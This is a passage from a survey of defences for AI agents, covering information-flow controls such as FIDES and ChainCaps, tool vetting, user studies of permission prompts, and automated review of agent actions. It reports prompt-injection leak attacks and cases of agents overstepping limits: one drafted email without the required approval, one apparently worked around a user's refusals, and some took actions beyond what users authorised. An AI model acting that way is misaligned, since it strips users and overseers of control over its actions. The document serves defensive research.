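Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent and CaMeL. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The ordinary agent puts every tool result straight into the conversation.

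| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four environments, label checks cut the ordinary agent's utility from about 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, raised it to 50%. Travel is the exception. The policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation, so the checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's utility there, but GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and current ones would probably handle variables better.

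Better models can't recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule is meant to prevent.

Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded, excluding some that the benchmark had misjudged. None succeeded against either agent once the checks were on. However, the researchers had labelled a field untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. The result therefore shows that the checks work with the right labels, but not that anyone could have chosen those labels without knowing the attacks. FIDES also hid data only for integrity reasons in these tests, so the utility figures give little indication of how much keeping data secret would reduce utility.

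*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a successor called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans. Prudentia completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without planning around them.

Developers can also use FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. That version treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so existing tools keep working, but a forgotten label leaves a gap without causing an error. LLVM's control-flow integrity has the same trade-off when it allows calls into libraries built without protection.

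### Budgets in ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps to stop leaks like the salary email. It labels data by where it may go instead of by who may read it. It runs as a proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP tool servers, and needs no changes to either.

Each value has a budget, the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry pairs an operation with a scope, such as sending email to company addresses or writing files in a reports folder. An entry also covers anything narrower, so permission to write in the reports folder includes its subfolders.

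Let *B*(*v*) be the budget of value *v*. ChainCaps applies three rules:

1. **Source.** A value that enters from source *o* gets the budget that the manifest sets for that source:
   *B*(*v*) = Init(*o*)
2. **Transfer.** If tool *t* uses values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ to produce *y*, then *y* keeps only what all of them allow, within the tool's own limit, Pass(*t*):
   *B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)
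3. **Sink.** A call to *t* with arguments *a* requires a particular permission, Req(*t*, *a*). The call goes through only if every value *x* that contributed to the arguments has that permission:
   Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ *B*(*x*)

For the salary report, suppose the manifest lets salary data appear only on the user's screen. Public web data may go anywhere, and the summariser adds no limits.

| Step | Value produced | May appear on screen | May go out by email |
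|---|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | Salaries | Yes | No |
| Fetch the benchmarks | Benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise both | Summary | Yes | No |

For these two sinks, the transfer rule gives

*B*(summary) = {screen, email} ∩ {screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen}

The fourth step needs permission to email the distribution list. The summary doesn't have it, so ChainCaps blocks the email, but the user can still read the summary on screen. Translating the summary, shortening it or turning it into a chart wouldn't restore the missing permission. If the company were happy for staff to see the figures, it could add permission for emails to company addresses to the spreadsheet's budget, and the agent could then send the same summary to an internal list.

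### The non-amplification theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that no chain of calls can give data a permission that its sources lacked. Let *O*(*a*) be all the sources that contributed to the arguments *a*, directly or through any number of steps. If ChainCaps allows the call without a special exception, then

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every *o* in *O*(*a*)

The proof starts from the sink rule, which requires the permission to be in the budget of every contributing value. Each of those budgets is computed only by intersecting the initial budgets of the value's sources, and intersection can remove a permission but never add one. A permission that satisfies the sink rule must therefore have been in the initial budget of every source.

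This removes the need to review sequences of tools in advance. With 20 tools there are 160,000 chains of four calls, but only 20 tools to describe, and the theorem covers longer chains too. It rests on several assumptions:

- The manifests describe every source, tool and sink correctly.
- All the relevant calls go through the proxy, and the proxy can see the data move.
- Nobody has tampered with the proxy or the tool servers.
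- Data moves openly, not through covert channels or the model's hidden state.

The first condition is the hardest to satisfy in practice, and the mathematics gives no protection when it isn't met. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, ran the ChainCaps software on simulated collections of 10 to 400 tools. With correct manifests, it blocked every attack in the test. When a confidential source wrongly started with permission to send data out, no later step corrected the mistake. A second program, based on different labels, made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 paths that Karunanithi compared, so the weakness isn't peculiar to ChainCaps.

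### Many labels or a few bits

Jiang and colleagues also argue that a single sensitivity label per value is a poor way to express such policies. If a policy can allow or forbid each of *m* sinks independently, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations, and a system with one label per value needs a different label for each combination. A budget needs only *m* bits, one for each sink. With 20 sinks, that is 20 bits instead of 1,048,576 labels.

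The budget expresses no more than the full set of labels would, since *m* bits also have 2ᵐ possible values, but it is far easier to write down and combine. The argument is strongest against ranked levels such as public, internal and confidential. If one document is fit for email but not for a public website, and another is fit for the website but not for email, no ranking can order the two correctly.

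FIDES's sets of readers don't form a single ranking from lowest to highest either. Jiang and colleagues accept that richer forms of information-flow control can encode many such policies, so their argument isn't an objection to information-flow control as a whole.

### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks. Of these, 56 included an attack meant to move restricted data to a forbidden sink or misuse it in some other way. The other 26 were harmless, such as writing reports and sending approved messages. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without. Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the harmless tasks.

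| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The researchers chose tasks that focus on harmful compositions, so the rates without ChainCaps don't show how often agents leak data in ordinary work. They also counted an attack as successful only if restricted data reached, or helped authorise, a sink outside its budget. The test therefore measures how well ChainCaps enforces its budgets, not whether the budgets match what a company wants to prevent.

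Seven of the 12 kinds of attack never succeeded with ChainCaps on. Most of the remaining successes involved prompt injection, shells, or scripts that the agent wrote and ran later. The proxy can inspect the command an agent sends to a shell, but not everything the command does inside the computer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that stopping these attacks would require monitoring the operating system or the network.

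To see which parts of ChainCaps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and replayed 163 recorded runs. Removing the intersection rule reduced the share of attacks blocked by 17 percentage points, the largest drop from any removal. The proxy typically added only 0.13 milliseconds to a call.

The researchers also used replays to compare ChainCaps with simplified versions of FIDES and PFI, a system that isolates tool calls from one another. They modelled the central idea of each rival and applied it to the recordings, without running either system. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attack runs, the simplified FIDES 16.1% and the simplified PFI 10.1%. The simplified FIDES gave each value one simple label, while the real one can use sets of readers and can hide data from the model. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of simple labels, but it is little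 evidence of how well FIDES itself would perform.

### When one secret restricts the whole conversation

The sink rule depends on knowing which values contributed to a call, and a model can draw on anything in its conversation. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the conversation and shrinks it whenever restricted data enters. Anything the model writes afterwards inherits that budget. An agent that has read the salary file can't then email a colleague about lunch, even though the message contains no salary data. For text the model writes, ChainCaps is in effect no finer than one label on the whole conversation.

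Removing this precaution lowered the share of blocked attacks by 7 percentage points. With it in place, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of hard harmless tasks. Resetting the conversation's budget at the end of each task reduced that to 20%. The main test didn't reveal this problem because ChainCaps allowed nearly all of its harmless tasks.

A reset is safe only if the model also loses access to the old conversation. Otherwise the salary figures stay in the model's context, but the proxy no longer tracks them as secret. Anything the agent saved to a file must also keep its budget, or the next task can read the file as if it were ordinary data.

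*Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" for labels that a call picks up from inputs that did not flow into it. It describes a method that estimates which inputs did flow into the call and drops the other labels. In tests, the method removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got past a policy on trust. It kept the labels on almost all, but not all, attack flows, so it gives up some certainty in return for fewer needless blocks.

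In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) keep the strict labels and instead limit what enters the main conversation. They prove that once a label stops an agent from sending something, further reading can't lift the block, because reading can only tighten a label. Their system lets the agent open a temporary branch that reads the risky data and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list, while the main conversation keeps its old label. Planted text can still make the branch pick the wrong item, so whoever sets up the system has to decide how far to trust the answer.

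APPA checks what a call is about to read as well as what the agent has already read. A check based only on earlier reads would allow a tool to fetch a confidential ledger and email it in one step. Across two sets of simulated tasks, APPA's utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Letting restricted data out on purpose

Some restricted data has to be shared. A payroll department sends salaries to a bank, and a board may need the figures in a report. Budgets that only shrink would prevent this, so these systems allow declassification, an explicit, authorised exception that lets data go where it otherwise could not.

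ChainCaps grants an exception with a signed token that works once, for a specific request and chain of data. An agent can't reuse the token to send the same report to someone else. APPA likewise ties each approval to the exact call and leaves the data's label unchanged, so the next email needs its own approval. The non-amplification theorem doesn't apply to calls that use an exception, and the remaining protection depends on who grants exceptions and how carefully.

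A system must also prevent an attacker from triggering the exception. Costa and colleagues point to an older idea, robust declassification, which permits an exception only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Microsoft built a trial policy of this kind for messages in Teams, its workplace chat program. If the agent has read only trusted data, the message goes out. If it has read something untrusted, the message goes out only when everyone in the channel is already allowed to read its contents. Otherwise the user gets a prompt listing who would gain access.

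That policy protects against attackers but not against honest mistakes. An agent that had read only the salary spreadsheet, a trusted internal file, could post the figures to any channel without the user seeing a warning. The user would see one if the agent had also fetched benchmarks from the web.

Exceptions can also add up. A policy might treat a yes-or-no answer about a confidential file as harmless because it reveals so little, but 20 such answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, which is enough to work out any whole-dollar salary up to about a million dollars. A policy that releases small answers therefore needs a limit on the total, just as a payment rule does.

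### One policy for the whole session

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which Schneider and colleagues designed, starts from the tools instead of the data. Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether it sends data outside the organisation, where on the network it may run and how long a session may last. Before a session starts, the Compositor merges the policies of all the tools the agent has asked for:

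- The session takes the highest sensitivity level of any tool, on a scale of public, internal, confidential and restricted.
- It may run only in network zones that every tool permits.
- It lasts only as long as the shortest limit allows.
- If any tool forbids sending data outside, the ban covers the whole session.

Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the merged policy, for the same reason that a ChainCaps budget can only shrink. The Compositor also rejects any session that combines a tool for confidential data with one that sends data outside.

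In the researchers' example collection, the file reader counts as a tool for confidential data and email as a tool that sends data outside. An agent with both, like the one preparing the salary report, could not start, even if the user only wanted to see the summary on screen or the file held a press release.

The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have approval for the most sensitive data in the session, and in taint mode this requirement doesn't apply. The researchers checked every combination of their 16 policies:

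| Combinations of policies | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count policies, not tasks, and they depend on how many policies are at each level, so they don't measure how much real work the Compositor would prevent. But the rules can be blunt. For example, the collection's only email policy conflicts with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent couldn't even read an internal wiki page and email it to someone.

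A second phase tracks what the agent reads. The session has a sensitivity level that rises when the agent reads something more sensitive and never falls. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The salary query raises the level to confidential, so the Compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. But the first phase's rules would have prevented any session from holding both the database tool and the upload tool, so the example seems to show the second phase working alone.

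Used that way, the second phase is much finer than the first, because it distinguishes a salary file from a press release. It is still coarser than ChainCaps, which can let a session send out data that never mixed with the secret. ChainCaps's advantage shrinks when all the data passes through the model.

### What a tool can do and what it does

All these systems need accurate information about tools. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how the amount of evidence affects the decision to admit a tool. They collected eight legitimate tools and eight malicious tools made by altering real ones but keeping their descriptions. A set of logical rules decided whether to reject each tool in repeated runs, each with more evidence.

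| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Legitimate tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Plus records of requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects seen in test runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance, as one would expect when malicious tools copy the descriptions of legitimate ones. Watching the tools run eliminated false rejections. Reading their source code then brought some back, because the analysis found everything a tool could do, even things it might never do in normal use. One of the two wrongly rejected tools was a terminal controller for administrators, which is meant to run other programs and capture the screen, though both abilities are dangerous.

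There were only eight legitimate tools, so the difference between none and two is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The rules admitted every other legitimate tool only with restrictions, a milder consequence that the count leaves out.

ToolGuardian also checks calls while the agent works, using rules about which actions are dangerous together, but it doesn't track individual values from one call to the next. In one case, a tool that reads a database and another that updates GitHub projects both passed the admission test, but ToolGuardian blocked the agent from using the second after the first because database records could end up on an outside service.

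Ravindran and Deochake tested their full rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and eight with several, and the rules judged all of them correctly. They had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score was likely. A more informative test was to remove the rules about combinations from a version written as ordinary code. That version still judged all 12 single actions correctly, but it allowed four harmful sequences that the full version had blocked.

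## Who writes the policy and how people use it

The guarantee that ChainCaps offers holds only if its manifests are correct. Jiang and colleagues measured how much depends on that condition by running ChainCaps with manifests of three different standards:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Guided by a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

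The percentages match 11, 10 and 3 attacks stopped out of 11, so the test may have been small. Even so, the same rules stopped every attack with expert manifests but only about a quarter with naive ones, and half of the harmless tasks failed as well.

A fine-grained policy can lose both security and utility, because some of its entries can be too permissive while others are too strict. Suppose someone writing manifests for the salary report allows every file on the company drive to be emailed, without noticing that this includes the salary spreadsheet. They also aren't sure what the summariser does, so they limit its output to the screen. The agent can then email the spreadsheet but not a summary of a press release. A flat ban on email would also have blocked useful work, but it would have stopped the agent from emailing the spreadsheet.

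More entries also mean more chances to get one wrong. If a harmless task depends on *k* entries, and each has an independent chance *q* of being too strict, the task goes through with probability

(1 − *q*)ᵏ

If a policy has six entries and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six are right is about 53%. A single error, such as a budget set too high for a confidential source, may be enough to cause a leak.

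Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the manifests limits ChainCaps more than delay or compatibility with particular models does. Their software includes a checker for common mistakes, such as sources that no entry covers and permissions with unlimited scope. If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps uses words in the tool's name and description to predict whether it can have an outside effect. This method caught every tool in their collection that could have one, but it also flagged many that couldn't. The checklist worked better, giving most of the protection of expert manifests with no loss of utility. But a checklist is most useful to people who know what each tool does, and many users of agents don't.

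### Rules that leave the decision for later

Yan tested simpler rules with people of that kind. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software each supervised the same scripted day of an agent's work, which contained 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants used one of three designs:

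- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on actions that a language model had escalated to them. The model escalated 10 of the 18, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

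| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach actions blocked | Overreach prompts that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed nearly all necessary actions under every design.

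Participants set 114 of the 140 standing rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan argues that "ask" is therefore not a neutral compromise, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes.

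The coarse categories may explain part of this. Three of the four contained both necessary and overreach actions, so "allow" would have let overreach through and "never" would have blocked necessary actions. A rule based on a tool's name has the same problem. But in the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't have known this because they wrote their rules before seeing the day's actions.

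It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more overreach. Prompt fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they saw fewer prompts than people under per-action approval. Selection could explain some of the gap, because participants who banned a category never saw its prompts, so their refusals are missing from the last column. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of overreach actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

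Yan compared whole designs that differed in who wrote the rules and in the timing and scope of decisions, so we can't tell from the study which feature made the difference. The model in the automated design could only allow an action or escalate it, so a person had to decide on every overreach action. The result is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer that can block actions. The setting was also artificial, since participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with none of their own money or data at stake. They reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

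### From a preference to an enforced rule

Once a rule is written, a system must turn the user's choice into something software can apply, and then apply it. Michael and Roesner used these steps to compare the 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents in their survey. Some of the proposed systems belong to more than one group in the table.

| Step | 21 proposed systems | Five commercial agents |
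|---|---|---|
| Users state what they want | Six accept plain language, five offer fixed choices, three use security labels, three accept structured rules or code, and five ask for nothing | Four offer fixed choices, and ChatGPT's agent mode offers none |
| The system derives its rules | Nine use the user's rules as written, two translate them by a fixed procedure, four have a model translate them, and seven have a model predict them | A model infers some permissions in Claude's chatbot and ChatGPT's agent mode |
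| The system enforces the rules | Twelve use methods that give the same answer every time, and six others rely on a language model | Four ask the user, and two of those four, Claude's chatbot and Codex, also use a language model |

The commercial agents didn't always follow the user's permission settings. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call needed no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. The user could prevent it only by removing access to the tool.

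Permissions could also last longer than the user wanted. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, started each new session without the permissions from earlier ones, but an old session kept its permissions when reopened. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw them within the app. Of the 21 proposed systems, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Products like Claude Cowork change quickly, so the particular faults may not last.

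### Fatigue and the meaning of a refusal

A system that repeatedly asks for permission depends on people continuing to read the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed the number and familiarity of the requests, and pressure to deliver. The real figures may be worse, because people tend to describe their own habits generously.

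Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

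Yan's participants refused far more often, rejecting about 60% of overreach when every action needed their approval. They saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language with details such as the amount or recipient. The testers read technical commands, often after seeing many more prompts. Clearer wording and fewer prompts might both help, but neither study isolates their effects.

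People also seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows several steps together, so a reader is more likely to notice if they are harmful in combination. But users may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the software, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

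Fatigue affects the rules people write as well as the prompts they answer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python. Permission checks were off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. A fine-grained policy can therefore become coarse as people add broad rules to stop the interruptions.

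Even a careful refusal may not achieve what the user wanted. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the developer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on with the work. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the developer couldn't tell and felt that it had worked around the refusals.

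A user who refuses an agent's call may object to its result, but the refusal usually blocks only that call. Salerno and colleagues contrast "do not read my passwords file" with a ban on any action that needs the password. Only the ban still applies if the agent finds the same password elsewhere. The Windows defence CCFIR had a similar gap in its list of sensitive functions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their agents how to respond to a block. OpenAI says it instructs Codex to find "a materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and Claude Code's automated mode hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These thresholds limit blocked attempts but don't detect whether the agent's next route leads to the same forbidden result. Detecting that still depends on the agent's judgement or on another check.

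### Predicting what a user would choose

If people dislike both writing rules and answering prompts, a system could try to learn their preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data they would let an imaginary assistant share with various tools, from a music player to a tax service. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier decisions, background and attitudes to privacy. The model also received confident predictions from a second method, which looked for people with similar preferences.

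The combined system was right 85.1% of the time, but a program that granted everything would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the answers in the test were grants. With no record of a person's decisions, the system scored 66.9%. A record covering one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7%. The full system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

Wu and colleagues could reduce the errors by acting only on confident predictions. Accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user had to decide the rest. The system also did badly with inconsistent people. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

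The test counted only answers of "always share" and "never share". It left out one-off answers, the closest thing to the "ask" that most of Yan's participants preferred. The system may therefore work best for people who have already made up their minds, who could also most easily write a rule.

A system can predict a user's choice accurately and still make a bad decision. Nearly all participants (97%) shared some data that the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that copies these choices will also share too much. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as lasting preferences, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system trained on a tired user's approvals would keep granting those requests after the user had rested.

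### Having a model draft the rules

A model can instead write a policy for a person to check. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user types a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and a model turns it into a formal permission. The user can edit the permission before it takes effect. When the system refuses a call, it shows which permission is missing, so the user can add that one instead of something broader.

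This way, the user doesn't have to learn a policy language but must still understand what the draft allows. For example, two permissions can overlap, so deleting one may leave the access in place under the other. *AC4A* makes the user responsible for managing such overlaps.

The model may also misclassify the tools. Yan built a program that uses a language model to assign each tool to categories, such as sending or deleting, based on its name, description and arguments. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the model was wrong but confident.

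Yan chose many ambiguous tools for the test, so the error rate for ordinary tools may be lower. But errors add up across a collection. If an agent had five tools that could send data out and the model missed each with an independent probability of 14%, it would catch all five only

0.86⁵ ≈ 47%

of the time. A rule against sending would then have a gap more often than not. The test also used honest descriptions, whereas a malicious tool could have a misleading one.

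As future work, Jiang and colleagues propose generating manifests automatically from both a tool's documentation and its observed behaviour, which could catch some false descriptions. Until someone tests this, the safest use of a model is probably to write a first draft for an expert, because the checklist result shows that structured help can work. A draft is less promising for a user who would approve it as readily as any other prompt. Progent's option to require human approval only for changes that expand a policy would at least give that user less to approve.

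### Having a model review each action

The large vendors have chosen automated review. Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate model to check Claude Code's riskier calls and block those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that decides, in the user's place, on each request Codex makes to leave its sandbox. The reviewer doesn't widen the sandbox.

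The best evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's experiment with testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. The experiment shows that a model can outperform people who are clicking through prompts, which is easier than outperforming people who review each command carefully.

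Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

In an earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

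Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on such cases. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go or how much risk was acceptable. Yan notes that automated review missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. A more detailed policy can't fully solve this, because the missing information is what the user meant.

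Automated review only partly addresses the composition problem. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls, so it can judge an email in light of a file the agent has just opened. It also treats a chain of shell commands as one action. But Anthropic hides tool outputs from the reviewer so that text planted in them can't influence it. The reviewer might stop the salary email because the agent had opened a file called salaries.xlsx, but it would have no such clue if a settings file with an ordinary name contained a private access key.

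These reviewers also don't check every action. Auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the user's project, which Anthropic considers easy to inspect and undo. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that the Codex reviewer judges only requests to cross a boundary, and warns that it is "not a deterministic security guarantee". It also cautions that broad permission rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. Auto mode avoids part of this problem by ignoring user rules broad enough to allow any program to run.

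### Defaults set by administrators

An administrator can write rules that individual users would struggle with. A company's security staff can list its own domains, mark the payroll folder as confidential and decide which services may receive customer data. They do this work once for everyone, and they can supply the expertise that ChainCaps needed for its best results. Anthropic lets administrators choose the starting mode for their whole organisation, turn auto mode off, and add rules against actions that the reviewer must never approve, even if a user asks for them. Most of Yan's participants avoided making that kind of commitment.

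Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a US company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. This shows that a company can introduce a central default, but not that the default prevents more harm than the lists did.

Someone using an agent at home has no administrator, so the vendor's defaults serve as the policy. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and at first it trusts only the project the user is working on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode on every plan. The handbook adds that a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or turn off permission checks. People often download projects from strangers, who could otherwise use that file to set the policy for them.

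A central default can be too strict for some users and too loose for others, as Michael and Roesner illustrate with passport details. A mistake in the default also affects everyone at once. Users who find it too strict may look for a way to turn it off. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. Banning all outbound email after an agent reads a confidential file might therefore give less protection than banning only emails that use the file, if the stricter rule drives people to agents that the company doesn't control.
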